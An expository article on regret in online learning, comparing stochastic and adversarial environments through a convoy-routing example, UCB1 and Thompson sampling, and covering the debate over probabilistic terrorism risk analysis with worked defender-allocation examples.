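# Stochastic and adversarial environments in online learning and robust optimisation

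## What a learner does and what is promised about it

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies decisions made in sequence, where the learner sees the outcome of each decision before making the next. Its theory consists largely of guarantees that a given decision rule will do nearly as well, over many rounds, as some standard of comparison. Every guarantee depends on an assumption about how the outcomes are generated. The two standard assumptions are that they come from a fixed random process and that they are chosen by an opponent who may be trying to harm the learner. Robust optimisation, which deals with plans made once on uncertain data, requires a similar choice between assumptions.

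A dispatcher sends a convoy by one of ten routes every day. In the first case, weather is the only danger. Each route floods or ices over with its own fixed probability, which the dispatcher does not know, and one day's weather does not affect the next (an idealisation, since storms last). A route that was bad on 40 of the last 100 days will then probably be bad on about 40% of future days. If the danger is instead an ambusher, the same record would not support that inference, because the ambusher may have left a route alone to draw the convoy on to it.

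The same problem arises in practice in computer networks, where a sender picks a path for each packet of data and wants to keep delivery time short. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) uses that example, and illustrates the hostile case with a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every slot machine in every round. The field also takes its vocabulary from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so an action open to the learner is called an *arm*.

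### One round

The learner has K arms and plays for T rounds, the *horizon*. Each round runs as follows.

1. The environment fixes a *loss* for every arm, a number from 0 (nothing went wrong) to 1 (as bad as possible).
2. The learner picks one arm without seeing those losses, possibly with the help of a random draw.
3. The learner pays the loss of the arm it picked.
4. Feedback arrives.

Many papers use rewards instead of losses, where a reward is 1 minus the loss. Feedback comes in two main kinds. With *full information*, the learner sees the losses of all K arms. With *bandit feedback*, it sees only the loss of the arm it played, so it must sometimes play an arm that looks worse to find out about it. For example, a dispatcher who sends a convoy down one of ten roads has full information if scouts report on all ten, and bandit feedback if she hears only whether the convoy got through.

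According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the classical model is also stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. In this model, a dispatcher who loses a convoy on Monday is just as well equipped on Tuesday.

### Regret

Write $\ell_{t,i}$ for the loss of arm i in round t, and $I_t$ for the arm the learner plays. The *regret* after T rounds is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single arm in hindsight:

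$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{t,I_t} - \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{t,i}$$

The idea of regret is older than online learning. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces it to Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. John Milnor seems to have suggested the word "regret", which Savage disliked as "charged with emotion". James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games in 1957.

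Here is a case small enough to work by hand, with three routes, five days, and losses of 0 (arrived) or 1 (lost).

| Day | Route A | Route B | Route C | Learner plays | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | C | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 3 | | 3 |

The learner lost three convoys. Taking route B every day would have lost two, so the regret is 1. At least one route was safe each day, so the schedule A, B, B, A, C would have lost none. Why not compare the learner with that schedule instead?

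If the ambusher leaves one of the ten routes open at random each morning and blocks the other nine, the dispatcher's expected loss is 0.9 per day whichever route he chooses, while the perfect schedule loses nothing. Every learner falls behind that schedule at the same expected rate, so the comparison doesn't distinguish good learners from bad ones. Comparing the learner with a fixed route avoids this problem, because each fixed route is also blocked on about nine days in ten. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, compare the search for the best sequence of actions to looking for a needle in a haystack. They add that a constant benchmark moves the assumption of stationarity from the environment into the definition of regret, so the environment may change while the benchmark stays the same.

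This makes regret a fairly modest standard in two ways. First, if route A is safe on odd days and route B on even days, each fails half the time, so a learner that also fails half the time has no regret, even though alternating between the routes would always have been safe. Orabona acknowledges that for arbitrary sequences a single competitor is no longer obviously a good one, and also covers benchmarks that change over time. Second, low regret does not mean low loss. An ambusher who blocks all ten roads every day destroys every convoy but causes zero regret, because no road would have been better. To cause regret, an adversary has to leave some arm good and keep the learner from choosing it.

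### Three environments

What separates the environments is who knows what, and when.

In a *stochastic environment*, each arm has a fixed distribution, and every round brings an independent draw from it. The environment does not respond to the learner's choices.

An *oblivious adversary* may know the learner's algorithm in full, but it fixes the whole table of losses, T rows by K columns, before the first round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) also allows this adversary to draw the table at random from a distribution of its choosing, which makes the stochastic environment a special case.

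An *adaptive adversary* chooses the losses one round at a time. Before it sets the losses of round t, it sees the arms that the learner played in rounds 1 to t − 1, but not the learner's random draw for round t.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the loss in round t as a function $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ of all the learner's actions so far. The adversary is oblivious if $f_t$ depends only on the current action, $x_t$, and adaptive if $f_t$ may also depend on earlier actions. The difference matters only when the learner randomises, because an adversary that knows a deterministic learner's algorithm can work out its choices in advance.

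Ordinary regret is hard to interpret against an adaptive adversary. If the dispatcher had used route B all season, the ambusher would have moved, and the losses under B would have been different. Arora and colleagues therefore propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's losses with those it would have suffered if it had played differently from the start.

### Gap and pseudo-regret

In a stochastic environment there is a second natural choice of best arm, the one with the lowest mean loss. The *gap* of arm i, written $\Delta_i$, is its mean loss minus the lowest mean loss. *Pseudo-regret* compares the learner with the arm that is best in expectation:

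$$\bar{R}_T = \mathbb{E}[L_T] - \min_i \mathbb{E}[L_{T,i}]$$

Here $L_T$ is the learner's total loss over the T rounds, $L_{T,i}$ is the total loss of arm i, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value.

In the stochastic case, pseudo-regret is the sum over arms of each arm's gap times its expected number of plays, $\bar{R}_T = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]$, where $N_i(T)$ counts the rounds in which the learner plays arm $i$.

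If weather produced the losses in the table, with means of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B and C, then route A is the best arm, although B did better that week. A dispatcher who had settled on B, A, C, A, A beforehand plays an inferior arm twice, at 0.1 each, so the pseudo-regret is 0.2. If the three routes' losses are independent of one another, the expected regret of the same schedule is about 0.81. Expected regret is higher because it compares the schedule with whichever route did best that week, and this benchmark is harder because one of the three routes usually has a lucky week.

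Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret and can be much smaller. If every arm has mean loss 0.5, pseudo-regret is zero for any learner, but Slivkins shows that expected regret still grows like $\sqrt{T \log K}$, because the best arm in hindsight has, by chance, a total loss below its expected value. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi choose pseudo-regret for the stochastic setting because such random fluctuations generally rule out a bound on expected regret better than order $\sqrt{T}$, while pseudo-regret can stay logarithmic.

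Anyone comparing two guarantees should check which quantity each one bounds. The difference between pseudo-regret and expected regret hardly matters against an oblivious adversary, because a pseudo-regret bound that holds for every table of losses also bounds expected regret, as *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) points out. This implication can fail against an adaptive adversary.

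### "For this distribution" and "for every sequence"

A stochastic guarantee bounds the pseudo-regret after T rounds for every set of distributions. The learner need not know the distributions, but the bound may depend on them, usually through the gaps, so the guarantee can be stronger for some distributions than for others. An adversarial guarantee bounds the expected regret for every table of losses, and the bound depends only on K and T. The only randomness is in the learner's own draws.

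An adversarial guarantee also covers the stochastic case, because it holds for every table of losses, including any that a random process generates. A stochastic guarantee does not extend to the adversarial case. The broader guarantee has a larger regret bound.

A learner can have a guarantee that holds for every sequence, as Orabona's opening example shows. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. If the numbers came from a fixed distribution with variance σ², a player who knew the mean would have an expected total loss of σ²T over T rounds, and the sensible measure of failure would be the excess over that. Orabona keeps this measure but drops the distribution, so the comparison is now with the best single guess in hindsight. Guessing the average of all past numbers then gives regret of at most 4 + 4 ln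 T on any sequence, even if the adversary sees the guess first. Over a million rounds, that is less than 60. The bound holds even if the future does not resemble the past, because one more number can shift an average of t numbers only by about 1/t. This rule does not solve the ten-route problem, because a dispatcher cannot send a convoy down the average of two roads.

The order of the quantifiers also explains how two results that look contradictory can both hold. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives both. For any stochastic environment with a positive gap, a standard algorithm has regret of at most a constant times K ln T divided by the gap. Yet for any algorithm and any horizon, there is a stochastic environment in which its regret is at least a constant times $\sqrt{KT}$. (Kosoy's "expected regret" is measured against the arm with the best mean, so it is pseudo-regret in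 the sense used here.) In the upper bound, the distributions are fixed while T grows. In the lower bound, the horizon is fixed first and the environment is then chosen to suit it, with a gap of about $\sqrt{K/T}$. For ten arms and a million rounds, that gap is about 0.0032. The learner would soon detect a gap of 0.1, and a gap of 0.00001 would add at most 10 to the regret over the million rounds. A gap of 0.0032 is hard to detect and adds about 3,200 if the learner plays wrong arms throughout.

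### What the growth rates mean

Lattimore and Szepesvári require a good learner to have regret that is *sublinear* in T, meaning that $R_T / T$ tends to zero. If regret is linear, the learner trails the best arm by as much per round, on average, in the millionth round as in the first, so experience has not helped it. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) calls average regret that stays above a constant "an epic fail".

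Consider ten arms, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1 per round. A learner that picks at random forever loses 0.09 per round to the best arm. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, give the best achievable rates under bandit feedback, up to constants, as $\sqrt{KT}$ against an adversary and the sum of $\ln T / \Delta_i$ over the inferior arms in a stochastic environment. With all constants set to 1, the figures are these:

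| Rounds | Random choice (linear) | $\sqrt{KT}$ | Sum of $\ln T/\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900 | 316 | 829 |
| 1 million | 90,000 | 3,162 | 1,243 |
| 100 million | 9,000,000 | 31,623 | 1,658 |

Multiplying the number of rounds by 100 multiplies the linear figure by 100 and the square-root figure by 10, and adds about 414 to the logarithmic figure. In the stochastic case, each wrong choice adds 0.1 to the pseudo-regret, so a pseudo-regret of 1,243 over a million rounds means about 12,400 wrong choices.

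The figures show how the expressions grow. They don't predict how much any particular algorithm will lose, because real bounds include constants that can easily be 10 or more. The logarithmic expression is smaller than the square root only when the horizon is long enough. At 10,000 rounds, in the first row, it is larger, and barely below the 1,000 that a learner would lose by playing a wrong arm every time.

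Knowing only that regret is sublinear is even less informative. Regret of $T^{0.99}$ is sublinear, but over a million rounds it is about 871,000, which is most of the maximum possible loss. A guarantee should give the rate, the constant and the horizon at which the average regret becomes small enough to be useful. With a bound of $\sqrt{KT}$, the average per round is at most $\sqrt{K/T}$, so ten arms need 1,000 rounds to bring this bound down to 0.1 and 100,000 rounds to reach 0.01. Halving it takes four times as many rounds.

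When guarantees must hold for every sequence, a natural goal is to find the algorithm with the smallest worst-case regret, called the *minimax* algorithm. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) uses "minimax regret" to mean the regret that the best algorithm achieves on a problem. Robust planning applies the same principle to a decision made once, and considers the worst case over an *uncertainty set*, the collection of data values or distributions for which the plan must hold.

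## Deciding whether the environment is indifferent or hostile

An adversarial guarantee has a larger regret bound, so it is worth using only when there is some reason to doubt that the losses come from a fixed distribution. An analyst can look for such a reason by asking, in order, whether the source of the losses can observe the learner's choices or the analysis behind them, whether it gains when the learner loses, whether it can change its behaviour, and how much it can change.

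### The four questions

An environment that does not observe the decision maker's actions cannot respond to them. A flood on route A has the same probability whether or not the dispatcher sends a convoy there, but the probability of an ambush may depend on where her convoys went last week. The usual formula for risk multiplies the probability of an event by its harm. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) corrects this by making the probability conditional on the decision maker's own actions when an intelligent adversary is watching. The adversary may also see the analysis, for example in a published risk assessment or in the code of the learning algorithm. A learner that randomises must hide its current draw as well. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) calls an adversary *anticipatory* if it can see the draw, as an ambusher could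 if the dispatcher chose tomorrow's route by dice and posted the result on the depot door.

An environment can respond to decisions without being hostile. A dirt road that gets worse with every heavy truck responds to a dispatcher's choices, but by a rule she can learn. An ambusher gains from lost convoys, so he looks for the response that hurts her most. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) similarly distinguishes natural or engineering hazards from terrorists or hostile states, who can observe a defender's vulnerabilities.

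Hostility matters less if the opponent can no longer act on it. If an enemy mined a road to destroy convoys and then left, the mines stay where they are, so the convoys' dispatcher can treat them as a fixed hazard.

The answer to the last question determines whether any useful guarantee is possible. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) restates the known result that an adaptive adversary with unlimited memory and sensitivity can force policy regret to grow linearly. Researchers therefore restrict the adversary, for example by limiting how many past choices it remembers or requiring some randomness in what it does. *Learning Safely* limits how strongly it reacts. For an ambusher, these limits correspond to how many days of convoy records he has, how precisely he can pick his road and how many men he can move overnight.

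### The ladder of environments

*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) describes a continuum from stochastic to fully adversarial learning, with mild seasonal change near the stochastic end and environments that react to the learner's actions at the adversarial end. Five levels along this continuum cover most practical cases.

| Environment | Answers to the questions | Convoy example |
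|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Does not respond or change | Each road floods with its own constant probability |
| Drifting | Changes, but has no stake in the result | Flood risk moves from road to road with the seasons |
| Partly corrupted | Someone with a stake alters a limited part of the losses | Weather, plus a saboteur with explosives for 20 attacks |
| Oblivious adversary | Has a stake and may know the algorithm, but commits itself in advance | An enemy fixes the season's ambushes before the first convoy |
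| Adaptive adversary | Has a stake, sees past choices and responds | An ambusher moves after each convoy |

An environment with a corruption budget is stochastic when the budget is zero and adversarial when the budget is as large as possible, according to *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (2024). *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries* considers adversaries that must draw from a given set of distributions. It finds that, for linear and polynomial function classes, a learner can cope with an oblivious adversary exactly when it can cope with an adaptive one.

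Assuming the most hostile plausible environment is not quite safe when conditions drift. If flood risk moves from road A to road B in spring, low regret against the best single road is not enough, because the dispatcher wants to match the best road in each season.

Against that harder benchmark, the achievable regret depends on how the distributions change as well as how much. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) proves that if the distributions switch abruptly, dividing play into Γ stable stretches, any bandit algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ in some environment, even if the losses have no random variation. A learner with full information can keep regret constant if there are only a few switches and little variation. If the distributions drift gradually, regret of order $\sqrt[3]{T}$ is unavoidable even with full information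 and a small total drift.

### Risk estimates that change the risk

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, examine what happens when analysts treat a hostile source as an indifferent one. They criticise the use of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for hazards such as reactor accidents, and which the US Department of Homeland Security adopted for terrorism. The version they consider multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds if it occurs and by the consequence of success.

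Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker understands the ranking. He avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He carries out the third. The estimate is self-defeating, since the attacks the experts called most likely now have probability zero. Reordering the list doesn't help, because he will choose whichever attack is in the middle.

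Another attacker has little idea what would work, so he tries whatever the defender's analysis ranks as most likely to succeed. This makes the estimate *self-fulfilling*, and a random ranking would be as accurate as the experts'. The experts may have produced identical figures for both attackers, but the true risks differ because the attackers use different decision rules.

### Two attack plans

Keeping the analysis secret would prevent both effects. Brown and Cox therefore add an example in which the attacker never sees it.

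The attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B, each on a different target. Both sides know that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6, and the attacker cares only about succeeding. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which reduces them to 200,000 at whichever target is attacked.

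In a conventional analysis, the defender predicts an attack on B and spends the whole budget there. This is correct if the attacker knows no more than the defender, because defending B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker learns whether B would work before he commits. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and he attacks B. With probability 0.4 he learns that it would not, and he tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The chance of a successful attack on A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

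$$\text{Defend B: } 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

$$\text{Split: } 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.12 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

The defender has the same information about the two targets as before, but how much the attacker will know when he chooses has changed. Splitting loses 100,000 more lives if an attack on B succeeds and saves 800,000 more if an attack on A succeeds, so it is better whenever success at A is more than one eighth as likely as success at B. Here, that means a probability of success at A above 0.075.

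Research need not change the answer. If it could only move B's chance to 0.8 or 0.4 and A's to 0.35 or 0.25, B at its worst would still beat A at its best, and the defender should still concentrate on B. If the attacker can check both plans fully, and picks A when both would work, he attacks A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Otherwise he stays at home. The same arithmetic gives the savings in each case:

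| What the attacker can find out | Probability of attack on A | Probability of attack on B | Lives saved by defending B | Lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Brown and Cox's numbers don't support their claim that the defender's risk is lowest in the last case. They base the claim on this being the only case in which there may be no attack, but an attack succeeds with probability 0.72 in both research cases, compared with 0.6 when the attacker learns nothing decisive. Checking both plans lets the attacker avoid some failed attacks without losing any successful ones.

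A defender who does not know which row applies has an uncertainty set of attack probabilities. The robust choice is the plan with the smallest maximum expected loss over that set, which here means splitting.

Records of past attacks can mislead in a related way. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the defender sees only the bottom row of this table:

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
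|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. A looks four times as dangerous as B only because elite attackers mostly chose it. If the defender strengthens defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

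### The case for ordinary probabilities

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) had defended the approach that Brown and Cox attack. They argue that all probabilities are conditional on what the assessor currently knows, and that judgments about terrorists are not fundamentally different in this respect from judgments about natural hazards or machines. This position is reasonable, because a seismologist's probability for an earthquake also reflects what the seismologist doesn't know, and nobody rejects it for that reason. Brown and Cox concede that the logic of assigning one probability to any event "seems impeccable for a single decisionmaker".

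Ezell and Collins's *Letter to the Editor* (2011), a reply published in *Risk Analysis*, called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when assessing probabilities. It also objected that toy examples do not show that the proposed methods would scale. Brown and Cox quote both points in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). They answer that analysts cannot take into account knowledge that terrorists have but analysts lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

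The two sides also disagreed about forecasting. The letter cited the standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision used by a US military programme for predicting crises. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the programme that found naive models could come close to those figures by relying largely on the previous period's outcome. A model that uses only that outcome misses the start and end of every conflict.

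The positions on conditioning are closer than their tone suggests. The figure of 576,000 is an ordinary expected value, in which the 0.6 and 0.4 express what the defender knows today about what the attacker will discover later. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information, but complain that the usual method doesn't. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can research B could assign a probability to that as well. Splitting saves 36,000 more lives if he can and 60,000 fewer if he can't, so she should split if the probability that he can exceeds 0.625.

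*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes a general method of this kind, which puts subjective probabilities on the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and reasoning. Trustworthy numbers for these are hard to find. Red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, can suggest what an attacker might try, though the National Academies observe that it does not directly support decisions about how to divide spending between defences. If the 0.625 question can only be answered with a guess, the robust plan has the advantage that it does not depend on the answer. More careful modelling does not fix the ranking of five attacks, because the attacker uses the finished estimate to decide what to do.

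### What a test of stationarity can show

A test of stationarity compares losses from different periods and flags a change if they differ by more than chance would usually produce. A flagged change is not evidence of hostility, since spring floods and a new ambusher can both make route A worse. The dispatcher can learn more by choosing routes at random for a while and checking whether roads become more dangerous after she uses them, which would not happen if the danger came from weather that is independent of her choices.

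An adversary may be present even when the data show no sign of one. Suppose that an ambusher blocks each road exactly as often as floods would, independently from day to day, and abandons this pattern only after round 10,000. Until then, the losses have the same distribution as if floods had caused them. Any test with a 5% probability of a false alarm over those rounds therefore has only a 5% probability of detecting him, however much data it uses from before he deviates.

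An opponent may have good reason to wait. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when his chance of success reaches a threshold, which a patient attacker sets close to 1. The defender can therefore learn little about him from a period without attacks.

In the standard learning model, waiting can do only limited damage because each loss lies between 0 and 1. An adversary has to deviate many times to cause large regret, and those deviations leave evidence. *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously* (2021) uses this fact to build an algorithm that estimates the gaps, then keeps checking whether the estimates still seem accurate and whether its regret against the apparently best action is still tolerable. In a stochastic environment, both checks pass with high probability. If either fails, the algorithm starts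 again. An adversary can escape detection only by keeping the regret tolerable, so the algorithm works without establishing whether one exists. This is of little use to a dispatcher for whom losing one particular convoy would be unacceptable.

Bandit feedback makes detection harder because the learner observes only the arms it pulls. In the related problem of identifying the best arm, *Best of both worlds* (2026) derives a lower bound from two environments that have different best arms but produce observations too similar for the learner to tell apart reliably.

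A learner that does well under a fixed distribution is especially vulnerable to changes in the distribution, because it rarely plays arms that look inferior. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 between the best arm and the others, and a million rounds, the logarithmic rate with constants set to 1 implies about 1,380 plays of each inferior arm, of which only about 70 come in the second half. If one of those arms becomes the best at round 500,000, the learner tries it about once in 7,200 rounds and may take a very long time to notice. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves more generally that a policy with logarithmic regret in a stationary environment cannot achieve regret of smaller order than $T/\log T$ once the distributions can change abruptly.

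### Two errors

A learner that treats an adversarial environment as random loses its guarantee, and its regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A planner who makes the same mistake strengthens the target that seems most likely to be hit, and the attacker can then choose another. The harm may also appear late, after a long record of good results has convinced people that the method works.

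A learner that mistakes chance for an adversary keeps its guarantee but loses efficiency. It goes on trying roads that the evidence has already shown to be worse, and a planner making the same mistake guards places that nobody will attack. The learner can calculate an upper limit on this loss before it starts, but not on the loss from the opposite error. The loss may still be large. In Brown and Cox's example, splitting the defence sacrifices an expected 60,000 lives if the attacker can learn nothing decisive.

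## Learning when losses come from a fixed distribution

If weather is the only danger, the dispatcher can rely on her records, but with bandit feedback she adds to a route's record only by using it. If she always takes the route with the best record, a few early losses may lead her to abandon the best route permanently. If she keeps experimenting at a constant rate, she keeps incurring extra losses. In the running example, where nine of the ten arms have a gap of 0.1, a learner that already favours the best arm but picks at random in 10% of rounds incurs an average extra loss of 0.009 per round, or 9,000 over a million rounds and 900,000 over 100 million.

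A good learner therefore has to experiment less as evidence accumulates, and least with the arms that look clearly bad.

### UCB1

The standard rule of this kind is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", which the original version computes by adding a margin to each arm's average reward. With losses, the learner instead subtracts the margin from each arm's average loss.

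The learner first plays every arm once. After t rounds, it computes an index for each arm i from the arm's average loss so far, $\hat{\mu}_i$, and the number of times it has played the arm, $n_i$:

$$\hat{\mu}_i - \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

The learner then plays the arm with the lowest index. The square-root term is the *confidence width*. An arm's width shrinks each time the learner plays it and grows slowly while the learner plays other arms, so the learner never permanently stops playing any arm.

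The formula for the width comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent losses between 0 and 1 have the same mean, the probability that their average exceeds this mean by ε or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and the same bound holds for falling below it by ε or more. Setting ε equal to the width makes this bound $t^{-4}$. The index is therefore roughly the lowest mean loss that is plausible given the data.

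Choosing the arm with the most favourable plausible value is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. According to Kosoy, this works because the learner either picks a good arm or gets an observation that helps to correct an estimate that was too favourable. The second case can't happen very often, because each play narrows the arm's range of plausible values.

Suppose the dispatcher has tried each of three routes once. The convoy on route A arrived (loss 0), and the convoys on B and C did not (loss 1 each).

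| Round | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 − 1.48 = −1.48 | 1 − 1.48 = −0.48 | 1 − 1.48 = −0.48 | A | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 − 1.18 = −0.68 | 1 − 1.67 = −0.67 | 1 − 1.67 = −0.67 | A | 0 |
| 6 | 0.33 − 1.04 = −0.70 | 1 − 1.79 = −0.79 | 1 − 1.79 = −0.79 | B (tie with C) | |

In round 6 the dispatcher switches from route A, which has just succeeded, to route B, which failed on its only trip. One failure is weak evidence, and after three trips A's width is already much smaller than B's. The indices are negative, even though losses cannot be, because after so few trips the widths are larger than the whole range of possible losses.

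### Why the regret is logarithmic

To estimate how many times UCB1 plays an inferior arm, suppose first that every average equals the true mean and that the learner has played the best arm so often that its width is negligible. An arm with gap Δ then has the lowest index only while its width, which is $\sqrt{2 \ln T / n}$ after $n$ plays, is larger than Δ. The width falls to Δ after $n = 2 \ln T/\Delta^2$ plays.

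A proof has to allow for misleading averages. If UCB1 plays an inferior arm i, at least one of these statements must be true:

- The best arm's average loss is too high by at least its width.
- Arm i's average loss is too low by at least its width.
- Arm i's width is more than half its gap.

If all three are false, the best arm's index is below its true mean, while arm i's index is above its own true mean minus two widths. Two widths are at most Δ, so arm i's index is higher than the best arm's and the learner doesn't play arm i.

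The third statement becomes false after $8 \ln T/\Delta_i^2$ plays. This is four times the idealised figure because the width must now fall to half the gap. The first two statements are rarely true, and adding up their probabilities over all rounds and all possible numbers of plays gives at most π²/3, or about 3.3, extra plays. Auer and colleagues therefore obtain

$$\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)] \le \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta_i^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

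Each of these plays adds $\Delta_i$ to the pseudo-regret, so

$$\bar{R}_T \le \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i$$

Halving an arm's gap quadruples the number of plays needed to rule it out but halves the regret from each play, so the arm's total regret doubles. In the running example, the bound is 720 ln T + 3.9. It holds after any number of rounds, and the learner doesn't need to know T in advance.

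This bounds an average over possible runs, and a single run can be far worse. The best arm may do so badly at the start that the learner neglects it for most of the game. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the probability of regret of order T falls only polynomially in T, and that a rule can hardly improve on this without using the horizon. Someone who plays only once should therefore ask for a high-probability bound as well as one on the expected value.

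### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Herbert Robbins had proposed a procedure whose average regret tends to zero, but according to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), the smallest achievable regret remained unknown until Tze Leung Lai and Robbins found it in 1985. Their paper also introduced the upper confidence bound. Their index was generally hard to compute because it depended on the entire sequence of rewards from an arm, whereas UCB1 uses only the average reward and the number of plays.

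Their lower bound applies to *consistent* algorithms. An algorithm is consistent if, for every set of distributions in the class under study, its expected number of plays of each inferior arm grows more slowly than $T^a$ for every a > 0. This condition excludes rules such as "always play arm 1", which has no regret at all when arm 1 happens to be the best. For losses of 0 or 1, with arm means $\mu_i$ and lowest mean $\mu^*$, every consistent algorithm satisfies

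$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\bar{R}_T}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,(\ln p - \ln q) + (1-p)\,[\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence kl(p, q) measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, against a mean of q when the true mean is p.

The proof compares two environments. In the first, the best arm has a mean loss of 0.45 and arm i has a mean loss of 0.55. The second differs only in that arm i has a mean loss just below 0.45, which makes it the best. The learner can tell the two apart only by playing arm i. Each play provides about 0.02 units of evidence, so after n plays, data typical of the first environment have a probability of roughly $e^{-0.02n}$ in the second.

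If the learner plays arm i only 300 times in a million rounds of the first world, then in the second world it sees equally poor rewards from that arm with probability about $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, and rarely plays the best arm for almost the whole game. That alone gives about 2,500 expected wrong plays. With 691 plays, the probability is about one in a million and the expected number of wrong plays is about one. More generally, a learner that stops playing arm i after c ln T plays, with c below 1/kl, makes about $T^{1 - c\,\mathrm{kl}}$ wrong plays in the second world, which is a positive power of T, so the learner is not consistent. An algorithm can beat the Lai–Robbins bound in one environment only by doing much worse in another.

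The divergence is at least 2Δ², so each term of the lower bound is at most 1/(2Δ). When the means are near 1/2, each term is close to this maximum, and UCB1's proved coefficient of 8/Δ is about 16 times as large. The ratio is greater when losses are rare. If the best arm has a mean loss of 0.1 and the other nine have 0.2, the lower bound is about 20 ln T, compared with 45 ln T for means near 1/2 with the same Δ. UCB1's bound is 720 ln T in both cases because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the smaller variance.

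Later work removed most of this difference. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an analysis by Aurélien Garivier and Olivier Cappé that reduces UCB1's leading coefficient to 2/Δ, matching the idealised calculation above. A related algorithm, KL-UCB, computes its confidence limits from the divergence and comes arbitrarily close to the Lai–Robbins coefficient for losses of 0 or 1.

### Thompson sampling

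William Thompson proposed a different rule in 1933, with clinical trials in mind. For losses of 0 or 1, the learner begins by treating every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each arm and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule. In each round, it draws one value from its current distribution for each arm and plays the arm with the lowest draw. An arm with few plays has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the lowest draw and is played again. Nobody proved that the rule has logarithmic regret until 2012. In experiments by Zimmert and Seldin with fixed mean losses near 0.5, Thompson sampling did better than UCB1 and the other algorithms they tested.

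### When the gap is small for the horizon

Regret is logarithmic in stochastic environments only for a fixed gap, a condition often omitted when this rate is contrasted with the square-root order of regret in adversarial environments. In the running example at a million rounds, the Lai–Robbins expression gives 622 for gaps of 0.1 and about 6,200 for gaps of 0.01. For gaps of 0.001 it gives about 62,000, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 1,000, reached by playing a wrong arm in every round.

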